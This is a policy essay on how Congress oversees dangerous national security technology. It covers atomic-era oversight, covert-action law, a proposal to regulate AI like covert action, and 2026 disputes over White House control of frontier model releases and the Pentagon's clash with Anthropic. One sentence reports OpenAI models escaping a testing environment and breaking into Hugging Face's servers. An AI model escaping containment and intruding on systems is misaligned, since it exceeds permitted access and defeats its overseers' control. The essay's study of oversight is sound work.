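Few members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project's funding. Those who did were mainly the chairmen of four committees, who approved the money while officials hid it in several agencies' budgets. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 replaced this arrangement with a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission to run the program and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the commission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, the joint committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and no party could hold more than five of either house's nine seats. Members had no term limits and did not have to give up other committee posts to serve, so many stayed for years.

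The Act required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work and told every other agency to supply atomic information on request. Committee members could therefore argue about decisions that were still pending. Other legislators knew very little. Stuart Symington learned how many atomic weapons the military had and where it kept them only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971, though he had already served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for many years.

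All bills on atomic energy went to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which could report them to both houses. No other permanent joint committee in modern times has had that power. Normally a House committee and a Senate committee write separate bills, and negotiators from each house settle the differences. The Joint Committee sent both houses the same report, and if the houses still passed different versions, its own members negotiated the final bill. It employed about 20 staff at a time when the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks, and it could also borrow people from the agency it oversaw.

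From 1951, the commission had to submit certain decisions to the committee 30 days before acting on them, starting with agreements to share atomic data with other countries. This was a form of legislative veto, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1983. The committee seldom needed to use this veto, because the commission usually gave way first. The senators on the committee also used confirmations as leverage. Lewis Strauss, who became the commission's chairman in 1953, had withheld information he considered confidential advice to President Eisenhower. After Strauss left in 1958, the senators confirmed his successor, John McCone, only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run the commission.

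The committee formally had these powers from the start, but it was fairly passive until late 1949. The Congressional Research Service attributes its later strength as much to its members' personalities and circumstances as to the statute.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

One of the committee's most lasting effects on policy came from its inspection of American nuclear weapons in Europe. In late 1960 a subcommittee toured NATO bases where allied forces had aircraft and missiles that could carry American warheads. The law required the United States to keep custody of the warheads, but Chet Holifield, the committee's chairman, later told General Lyman Lemnitzer that this custody was only a token, according to the transcript of a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962). One base relied on commercial telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris. Holifield said the inspectors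 had worried about spies and saboteurs in unstable countries, and about allied officers seizing the weapons in "a Colonel's Revolt".

Harold Agnew, a physicist advising the committee, proposed an electronic lock that only Americans could release. The subcommittee took the idea to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose laboratories started work immediately, and recommended such devices in a secret report to President Kennedy. Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. In June 1962 he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American troops. In a memo attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), his science adviser predicted that the locks would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter unauthorized use by troops.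 The locks could not yet guarantee that an organized group would be unable to use a weapon it had seized.

The 1965 newspaper article *N.A.T.O. ALLIES HAVE NUCLEAR WARHEADS* (Papers Past) credited Congress with initiating tighter controls. That seems fair, although Kennedy went further than the committee wanted. Holifield complained to Lemnitzer that locks on weapons aboard American ships were unnecessary and might cause delays in a war.

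The episode suggests that legislators can influence how dangerous technology is built. A few members with clearances and good scientific advice found a problem in the field and helped to get a technical fix adopted. But the locks only protected the president's control of the weapons against disobedient officers and allies, and did nothing to stop a president from misusing them himself. Similar controls on military AI could prevent a coup by officers but make it easier for a president to carry one out.

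### From overseer to promoter

The committee's members wanted the atomic program to grow. In 1949 a subcommittee visited Berkeley and Los Alamos and came back enthusiastic about starting work on a hydrogen bomb at the highest priority, according to a paper for President Truman in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. Brien McMahon, then the chairman, argued for the bomb in a letter published as *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*. Later the committee pushed the commission to build civilian reactors faster and supported projects that the president's budget left out.

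Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who published a study of the committee in 1961, saw this sense of mission as its essential feature. That sense of mission helps explain why the committee learned so much, since officials had little reason to hide things from their best allies in Congress. It also left nobody in Congress well placed to doubt the program. The Congressional Research Service, drawing on Green and Rosenthal's study, says that few other members of Congress knew or cared much about atomic energy, and that both houses almost always followed the committee when it was united. Committee members and officials settled many important questions privately. In 1960 one member, Craig Hosmer, admitted he was sometimes unsure which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission. Symington was shocked by how much influence Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion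 program, had inside the committee. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

By then the public worried more about reactor accidents, nuclear waste and the spread of weapons. Critics objected that the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and in 1974 Congress split those jobs between two new agencies. Other committees took over parts of the Joint Committee's jurisdiction, and some of its own members lost their enthusiasm for nuclear power. A 1977 act of Congress abolished the Joint Committee and reassigned its functions.

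The same thing could easily happen to a joint committee on AI. Its members would probably join because they cared about the technology, and they would constantly hear that China was catching up. Congress could reduce the danger by rotating the members, giving the minority party its own technical staff, and letting at least one other committee see the same secrets. Each change would reduce the speed and discretion that made the executive willing to confide in the Joint Committee.

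### Intelligence after the Church Committee

The Senate set up a temporary committee under Senator Frank Church in 1975 to investigate the intelligence agencies, after the press reported that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had spied on Americans. The Church Committee found that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro, and had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters in the United States. The National Security Agency had obtained copies of millions of private telegrams. The Federal Bureau of Investigation had tried to break up lawful political groups and had sent Martin Luther King Jr. an anonymous letter that he read as urging him to kill himself. The committee also found that presidents of both parties had used these agencies to collect political information on critics and opponents, the abuse closest to entrenchment.

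Before the 1970s, the CIA told Congress about sensitive operations mainly through short oral briefings for a few committee leaders and one or two of their staff. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976 and the House did so in 1977, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023). Both committees have the same right the old atomic committee had to be kept "fully and currently informed", but the 9/11 Commission called intelligence oversight dysfunctional in 2004. This right evidently has little effect unless members insist on it and officials fear the consequences of ignoring it.

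In 1978 Congress also created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges decide whether the government may wiretap suspected foreign agents inside the United States. Unlike the committees, the court can refuse permission. But it meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. From 2006 it allowed the National Security Agency to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The public learned this in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked the court's order. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law the government had relied on never authorized the program.

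### How covert-action law works

A covert action is an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American government's role. In the 1980s Congress relied partly on an informal agreement with William Casey, the CIA director, about when he would report such operations. In 1986 Casey signed an addendum promising the Senate committee advance notice of certain shipments of military equipment. Months earlier, President Reagan had approved a secret transfer of missiles to Iran, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). Congress found out that November, after a Lebanese magazine reported the transfer.

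Congress rewrote the covert action law in 1991. The current text, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* in the U.S. Code, requires the president to sign a *finding* that the operation is necessary for an identifiable foreign policy goal and important to national security. The finding must name every agency with a significant role and indicate whether outsiders will take part. In an emergency, the president can approve an operation before the finding is written, but someone must record the decision at once and write the finding within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve an operation after the fact or authorize a crime, and agencies may not spend money on a covert action without one.

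Next, the president must report the finding in writing to both intelligence committees, normally before the operation begins. The agencies must tell the committees about significant failures and provide the documents they request, including the legal justification. These duties are subject to "due regard" for protecting sources and other very sensitive matters, which gives officials some room to withhold information. The president must also report any significant change to the operation.

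In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit notice of a covert action to eight members of Congress: the leaders of both parties in each house, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The other committee members still learn that a finding exists and get a general description of it. After 180 days, the president must either let them see the finding or explain to the eight in writing why they still cannot see it. The president can also delay notice until after the operation has begun, but must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The statute sets no deadline for this notice.

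The committees can't veto an intelligence operation, which under the U.S. Code can begin without their approval. Members who object can complain privately to the president or try to cut off the money, as Congress did for covert aid in Angola in 1976. By then newspapers had exposed the operation, which made it much easier to build a majority. While an operation is secret, the eight leaders can't explain to their colleagues what they want to stop.

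Another clause bans covert actions intended to influence American politics, public opinion or the media. It addresses entrenchment more directly than any other part of the statute, but it covers only covert actions, which by definition are aimed at conditions abroad. A secret domestic program would be illegal only if it broke some other law.

### Deeks's proposal for AI

In *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, Deeks (2023) proposes requiring the president to sign an "AI Determination" before the government uses a high-risk AI tool for national security. The determination would briefly describe the tool and name the agencies allowed to use it. The president would have to conclude that the tool was necessary for national security, its use would be lawful, and its benefits outweighed its risks. Soon after signing, the president would notify certain congressional committees,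 which would have a continuing right to hear about failures and significant changes.

Her examples of high-risk tools include AI that could start a war or use force on its own, AI that leads directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people, and AI that could cause a dangerous crisis if an adversary discovered it. If presidential sign-off proved too slow, cabinet members could sign instead. She expects the approval process itself to help, because lawyers and senior officials from several agencies would have to debate a tool before the president signed. According to a review in Lawfare, her later book, *The Double Black Box*, adds a notification requirement for some AI decisions, modeled on the War Powers Resolution, which makes presidents report to Congress when they send troops into hostilities. At Carnegie Mellon University in 2026, she defended the focus on procedure by arguing that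 people find it easier to agree on procedures than on substantive limits.

Deeks would also forbid high-risk AI that is intended to influence American politics or is highly likely to do so. This is stricter than the covert-action rule, which applies only to intended influence, and it would cover a deepfake made for foreigners that was bound to reach American voters.

But her definition of high risk is too narrow for domestic abuses. She sums it up as a significant risk of death, or of serious damage to foreign or military relations if the tool became public. An AI system that picks citizens for prosecution is one of her examples, but it might not meet that test. A system that monitors the president's critics without leading to arrests might not be covered at all. Congress could fix this by adding a trigger for any tool that a security agency uses on people in the United States.

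### An AI agent for cyberattacks

Suppose US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, wants an AI agent that can break into a rival's military networks, choose its own route and disable what it finds. If the CIA used the agent secretly for sabotage, the covert-action statute would apply, and Congress would normally hear about the operation in advance. But the statute exempts traditional military activities, and Congress specified in 2018 that these include clandestine military operations in cyberspace. The Defense Department must instead notify the armed services and appropriations committees within 48 hours after a sensitive cyber operation.

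The table uses invented dates and events to show what Deeks's proposal might add. In this example, Congress has given the president 48 hours to report a determination.

| Date | What happens | What Congress learns |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The president signs a determination for the agent | Nothing yet |
| March 3 | The White House notifies the committees | What the agent does, who may use it and why the president thinks it is lawful |
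| April 10 | The agent attacks a military network, and within minutes the damage spreads to a civilian power grid | Nothing in time to intervene |
| April 12 | The Pentagon sends the notice that existing law already requires | That an operation took place |
| Late April | The Pentagon reports the blackout as a significant failure | What went wrong, as far as the operators know, and more if members ask for the logs |
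| June | The supplier replaces the model inside the agent | Possibly nothing, if officials decide that the change isn't significant |

The biggest gain comes on March 3, when members could ask whether the agent can tell a military network from a hospital's and who can shut it off. They would have more than five weeks to object or try to restrict its funding. But Deeks asks for notice after the president signs, not before the agency uses the tool, so in a crisis the agency could launch its first attack before Congress receives any notice. Congress should require notice before first use, with an emergency exception like the one for covert action.

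A finding covers one covert action, which may last for years but has a stated purpose. A determination would cover a tool, and an agency might use the same AI agent thousands of times against different countries. Unless the law limited the targets or made the determination expire, one determination could authorize all of those uses.

### Speed, software and private owners

Deeks's proposal keeps the president's signature, the part of covert-action law that has worked best. Congress knows from the signed finding who approved an operation and on what legal basis, and the president cannot later blame a subordinate. The signature is more useful when AI is involved, because officials could otherwise blame the software. The atomic committee's use of its own scientific advisers would also work well for overseeing AI.

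The committee's pace would be too slow for AI. Kennedy's advisers expected to finish installing the locks in August 1964, nearly four years after the committee's tour of Europe. AI companies now release new models every few months. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) warns that even ordinary agency rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Congress can still examine the decisions that people make slowly, such as whether to buy an AI agent, which targets to allow and when a human must approve an attack. Once the agent is running, any limits on it must already be in its software or orders.

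The atomic committee could also visit the sites that posed the danger. Mark and Scher point out that nuclear weapons required infrastructure as well as scientific discoveries. Inspectors could visit the enormous data centers needed to train frontier AI, but a finished model can run on far fewer machines in many places. The same model may draft memos in one office and plan cyberattacks in another, so inspectors would learn little from finding a copy. They would need to see its instructions, permissions and activity logs. Deeks's approach suits software fairly well because it regulates uses, but it depends on agencies to admit that a use is high-risk.

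In its early years, the atomic committee could get nearly all its answers from one agency because the 1946 Act gave the government a monopoly on the materials for bombs and reactors. With AI, a private company trains the model and may be the only one that knows how it did so. Covert-action law requires the president and government agencies to report to Congress, so a similar AI law would leave out the supplier. Congress can subpoena a company, but it would do better to require every supplier of high-risk AI to give cleared congressional staff its test results and tell them when it changes the model. Otherwise, the Pentagon could tell Congress everything it knew about the blackout and still be unable to explain why the agent caused it.

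## White House control over the release of frontier models in 2026

Between June and December 2026, the Trump administration gained influence over when American companies release their strongest models and who gets them first. Congress passed no law giving it that role. The administration relied on an executive order, an export-control letter, private requests and a voluntary agreement, and it did not publish the central set of rules.

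### From a voluntary program to a 90-minute deadline

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. President Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with such abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models the framework covered. Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom officials would help choose, and later to the general public.

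The order also states that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing of AI models. But a standard clause at the end makes the order unenforceable in court, so a company could not rely on that statement.

Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, the publicly released version. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy later filed in a lawsuit over the framework. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

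Three days later, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) set out the two sides' very different explanations of what happened. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders backed the company on this point in an open letter. The government did not publicly describe a specific threat, so outsiders had little evidence to settle the dispute.

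On June 26, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and both models were available again the next day. According to the German broadcaster DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to terms that included proactively looking for security problems.

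By then, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began the release on June 26 with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved these companies, but OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their names with the government. The government has much more power if it can remove companies from the list than if it only receives the list.

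Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration cleared the model for wide release in early July, after Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested it and OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI had complied with a government request shortly after seeing the government shut down a competitor's best products in one evening. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, concluded that the voluntary program was really an involuntary licensing regime.

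### A framework without a public text

The administration finished its framework at the start of August and declined to publish it. An official told Axios that the text was unclassified but that this didn't mean the White House would "broadcast" it. Public knowledge of its contents comes mostly from people briefed at White House meetings. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) collects their accounts. According to these accounts, the framework covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. During a 30-day review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log access to it, and the developer's own employees could make only limited use of it. Officials from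 several parts of the administration would take part, so no single agency would be accountable for the result.

Selected companies reviewed the framework's text with officials on August 4. Open-source developers were largely absent, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Ten weeks later, in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

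On September 29 Trump added the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On December 3 the White House announced dates for carrying out the Accord, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. These measures could make the companies safer, but a voluntary accord gives Congress no legal right to read the auditors' findings.

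In November, staff at the Commerce testing center, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. This arrangement could put part of the center's work beyond the reach of Commerce's inspector general, and because it is informal, it is likely to leave fewer records.

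### What Congress had authorized

| Step | Authority the administration gave | What Congress had authorized |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 order | "The Constitution and the laws of the United States", with no statute named for the review | The agencies involved, but no program for reviewing models |
| June 12 letter to Anthropic | The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a rule on foreign military intelligence | Controls on exports, including emerging technology, but not clearly on the use of a model over the internet |
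| June request to OpenAI | None made public | No power to compel a limited release, though officials may ask for one |
| August framework | None made public | No review of models before release |
| September 29 Accord | The companies' consent | No power to enforce these commitments |

Only the June 12 letter rested on a power that Congress had clearly delegated for some purpose. Just Security noted that the June order invokes no statute, and that a compulsory permit system would need an existing statute or a new law. The letter got around this by treating access to a model as an export. It was an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells one company that it now needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment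 to particular Chinese buyers. The June 12 letter's ban covered every foreign national, which was unprecedented.

Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. One legal difficulty is that a Fable user receives answers, not the model's weights or source code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. Commerce also cited a rule about military intelligence in a short list of countries, though its order covered people from every country.

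Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on large numbers of another model's answers, so enough access might let them extract some of the technology. Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself count as controlled technology. That argument would support restricting dangerous answers more easily than banning all use. He called the legal basis plausible, while the Harvard essay called it novel and uncertain. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which supports the doubts because the bill would have been unnecessary if the 2018 Act already covered such access.

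Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued over the letter on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed much of the reason for a court to rule. The 2018 Act also exempts most export-control decisions from the statute under which companies normally challenge federal agencies in court. Congress accepted that exemption when the typical dispute concerned a shipment of equipment, but the exemption now also limits challenges to the government's power to withdraw a widely used AI model overnight.

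### What power over release could do for a president

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the administration's aims as strengthening cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure while keeping the country ahead in AI. There is a serious case for giving the government time with a model before its release. If a model can find flaws in the software that runs hospitals and banks, defenders need to find and fix those flaws before criminals get the same tool. The case grew stronger in July, when OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an incident involving about 700 AI agents. Even *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a harsh critique from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning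 think tank, grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

The arrangement would also be useful to a president who wanted to entrench himself. One reason is that the executive would have early access, for up to 30 days, to a model that the opposition, the courts and the press could not use. Forethought's scenarios involve exclusive access to AI far ahead of everyone else's, whereas a month's lead is usually modest and ends when the developer releases the model. It could still be valuable just before an election, or if AI progress became so fast that models a month apart differed greatly in ability. The June order calls for requirements on how the government may use the models, and the reported access logs could reveal misuse, but these protections depend on someone outside the executive being able to read the requirements and the logs.

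Officials also gain leverage over the companies. A frontier developer spends heavily on a model and recovers the money only by selling access, so even a short delay is expensive. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration able to hold up a laboratory's revenue can extract concessions, and that it could begin with demands about safety and move on to demands about speech. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly dictating what models may say as a condition of release. A company might give way on something small, such as how its chatbot describes a scandal, without outsiders learning that officials had asked.

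Selective approval is the most direct danger. The same think tank describes a hypothetical case in which the Republican National Committee becomes a trusted partner before an election and the Democratic National Committee does not. In another, a president holds back one company's model but clears a competitor's in which he or his family has invested. Neither decision would fit the June order's purpose for trusted partners, which is to promote secure innovation and protect infrastructure. But the administration has not published the criteria or the list of partners, so outsiders could not tell whether it had followed that purpose.

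The public record shows that the government made a company withdraw two models, had a say in who could use another and refused to publish its rules. It does not show officials using early access against opponents or trading approval for political favors. The evidence that politics affected the treatment of Anthropic is suggestive but inconclusive. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was fighting Anthropic in court, celebrated the June letter. These are good reasons to suspect favoritism, but an official worried about a real flaw in one company's safeguards might also have acted against that company alone. Commerce could have answered much of the suspicion by publishing its findings and the standard it applied.

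### Requests that produced no text

Several senators wrote to the administration in the summer asking for basic information about the framework. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that month that the White House had not done so. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators sent another letter in October, this time about the industry's influence over the rules. They were asking about rules that the companies subject to them had seen but members of Congress had not.

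On August 7, Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four agencies for the text of the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the program. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the June order set up for the government and companies to coordinate repairs to software flaws. It did not seek the classified tests. Within the ten days allowed for deciding whether to speed up a request, only the National Cyber Director's office gave a substantive reply, saying it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. None of the four agencies had produced any records when Protect Democracy sued on September 1.

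The group asked the judge for an early order because the records would quickly lose their value. New models were already going through the review, and every few weeks another would be released under rules nobody could examine. Its lawyers argued that Congress could not oversee the program without seeing its terms, and that courts could not review an action they could not identify. The two sides reached an agreement later in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the National Cyber Director's office nevertheless declined to produce key documents, in a letter to Protect Democracy that autumn. The lawsuit forced the government to answer formally, which the senators' letters could not do. But a requester who disputes a refusal usually has to argue over each withheld document, while the companies continue to release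 models.

An expiring law gave Congress stronger leverage. GOLD EAGLE depends on a 2015 statute that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, and a senior official acknowledged that without it the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". The protections were due to lapse on September 30. In August the Senate passed a stopgap bill extending them to December 11, and Protect Democracy expected the House to accept it. Members could have demanded to see the program's terms in exchange for an extension. The House had instead put a ten-year extension in its version of the annual defense bill, which would give up that leverage for a decade. However, letting the protections lapse would discourage ordinary companies from warning one another about attacks, and the review of new models could continue anyway because the statute supports only the clearinghouse.

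### Why Democrats could ask but not compel

Republicans controlled both houses throughout these events, and therefore the committees' subpoenas. Democrats could write letters but could not force anyone to answer them. A 1928 law does require executive agencies to supply information requested by seven members of the House oversight committee or five members of its Senate counterpart, but it is unsettled whether those members can enforce the requirement in court. A federal appeals court allowed such a suit in 2020, but the Supreme Court vacated the ruling in 2023 after the members dropped their case. The 2018 export law also lets the senior minority member of a relevant committee request information that Commerce has obtained under it. That might help an investigation of the June 12 letter, but not of a framework that rests on no export law.

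Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Their committees will then be able to subpoena the framework even if Republicans object. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. The new chairs can call the National Cyber Director and the head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy to testify. Congress created both posts and the Senate confirms their holders, so these officials have a weaker claim to immunity from testifying than a president's personal advisers.

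If the White House refuses, a lawsuit to enforce the subpoena could last through several generations of models. The committees may do better to subpoena the companies that saw the text in August. Companies have no executive privilege of their own, and because the administration showed them the document, it would have a harder time claiming that the text is a confidential presidential communication. A company that needs approval for its next model might not want to be seen as the source, but a subpoena would allow it to tell the White House that it had no choice.

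Congress will find it harder to change the rules than to read them. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, strong AI legislation is much more likely after the election but would need Trump's signature. The new majority could attach a condition to agency funding, such as a ban on reviewing models under terms that the relevant committees have not received. That condition would be narrow enough for safety testing to continue if the White House complied.

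### Bills that could limit the executive or arm it

Most critics of the secret framework do not want the government to stop reviewing dangerous models. Rozenshtein wrote in June that if the government intends to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set standards and a process. The Center for American Progress suggests a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. It describes the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both introduced in Congress, as early attempts to address some of these problems.

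A statutory kill switch would strengthen the executive by giving officials clear authority to do what Commerce did in June on doubtful grounds, and by removing a company's best legal argument against them. It could still leave the president weaker overall if Congress made it the only lawful way to stop a model. A president who then used an export letter would be acting against the will of Congress, and presidential power is at its lowest in that situation under Justice Jackson's framework from the steel seizure case. If Congress did not make the kill switch exclusive, officials could use whichever power, new or old, had the fewest conditions.

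The same question applies to the FRONTIER Act or any other law setting requirements for model releases. Published standards and written reasons would make it harder to punish one company for something a favored competitor also does. If restrictions lapsed after a deadline, the burden of going to court would fall on the government. Giving the committees the list of companies with early access would address the fear about political parties, and members could read sensitive parts in a secure room. A bill that required approval before release but let the president's appointees write the standards in secret would give the current arrangement a legal basis without fixing it.

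Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the most detailed outline from inside the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Amodei would require frontier laboratories to carry out risk assessments, accept outside testing and host evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would give the executive branch more power than it exercised in June, when it restricted models that already existed. Officials could stop a training run before the company had a product that customers would miss, and the public might never hear of it.

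The outside testers are the main check in this outline, since an official who ignored their findings would have to explain why. In a June essay, published days before the Commerce letter arrived, Amodei had also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Sacks dismissed the November plan as regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Large companies can bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, so he has a point, but they already have the advantage under the secret framework because they are the ones that have read it.

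## The courts and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Commerce Department lifted its June export controls before any judge ruled on them. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon lasted longer. By the end of September 2026, one federal court had found that the government unlawfully punished the company, while another had upheld a closely related penalty.

### Two limits and a deadline

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the relationship went well at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic loosened its usual terms to allow work such as offensive cyber operations,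 but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means letting AI choose and kill targets without human control.

Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. The company would probably learn that officials had broken the terms only if somebody told it.

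In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Hegseth made this general policy on January 9, 2026, when he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts this language gives up its own limits and relies on the government to obey the law. In practice the government's lawyers decide what the law allows until a court rules otherwise.

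Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. The company also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that "existing law was not written to address". For example, officials can already buy commercial records of people's movements and purchases, and AI could turn millions of those records into individual profiles.

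At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment pointed out that the Pentagon could have let its contracts wind down through ordinary procurement channels. Instead, on March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. One dates from 2010 and covers the Pentagon's national security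 systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the government had rarely used.

*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the 2018 act requires challenges to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9, one in that court and one before Lin in San Francisco.

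### What persuaded the California judge

Lin blocked the government's measures with a preliminary injunction on March 26. On August 27 she granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, finding the undisputed facts clear enough to decide those claims without a trial.

The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. He dated it March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the outcome. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic answered with sworn statements that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before use. The government offered no contrary evidence. Its lawyers later said that real-time access was not their "true concern" and argued that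 Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could try to do that, so only the government's distrust was specific to Anthropic.

Officials' conduct made that distrust hard to believe. Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would treat Anthropic as essential to national security. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

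Lin ruled for the company on three main grounds:

- **Retaliation.** The First Amendment forbids the government to punish people for protected speech. Once Anthropic had shown that its public criticism was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have done the same without it. It could not. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael's memo complained of its hostility in the press.
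- **Due process.** The government damaged Anthropic's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work, without telling it the accusations or letting it respond first. Lin saw no emergency that could excuse this. A hearing might have cleared up Michael's misunderstanding of how the company delivers its models.
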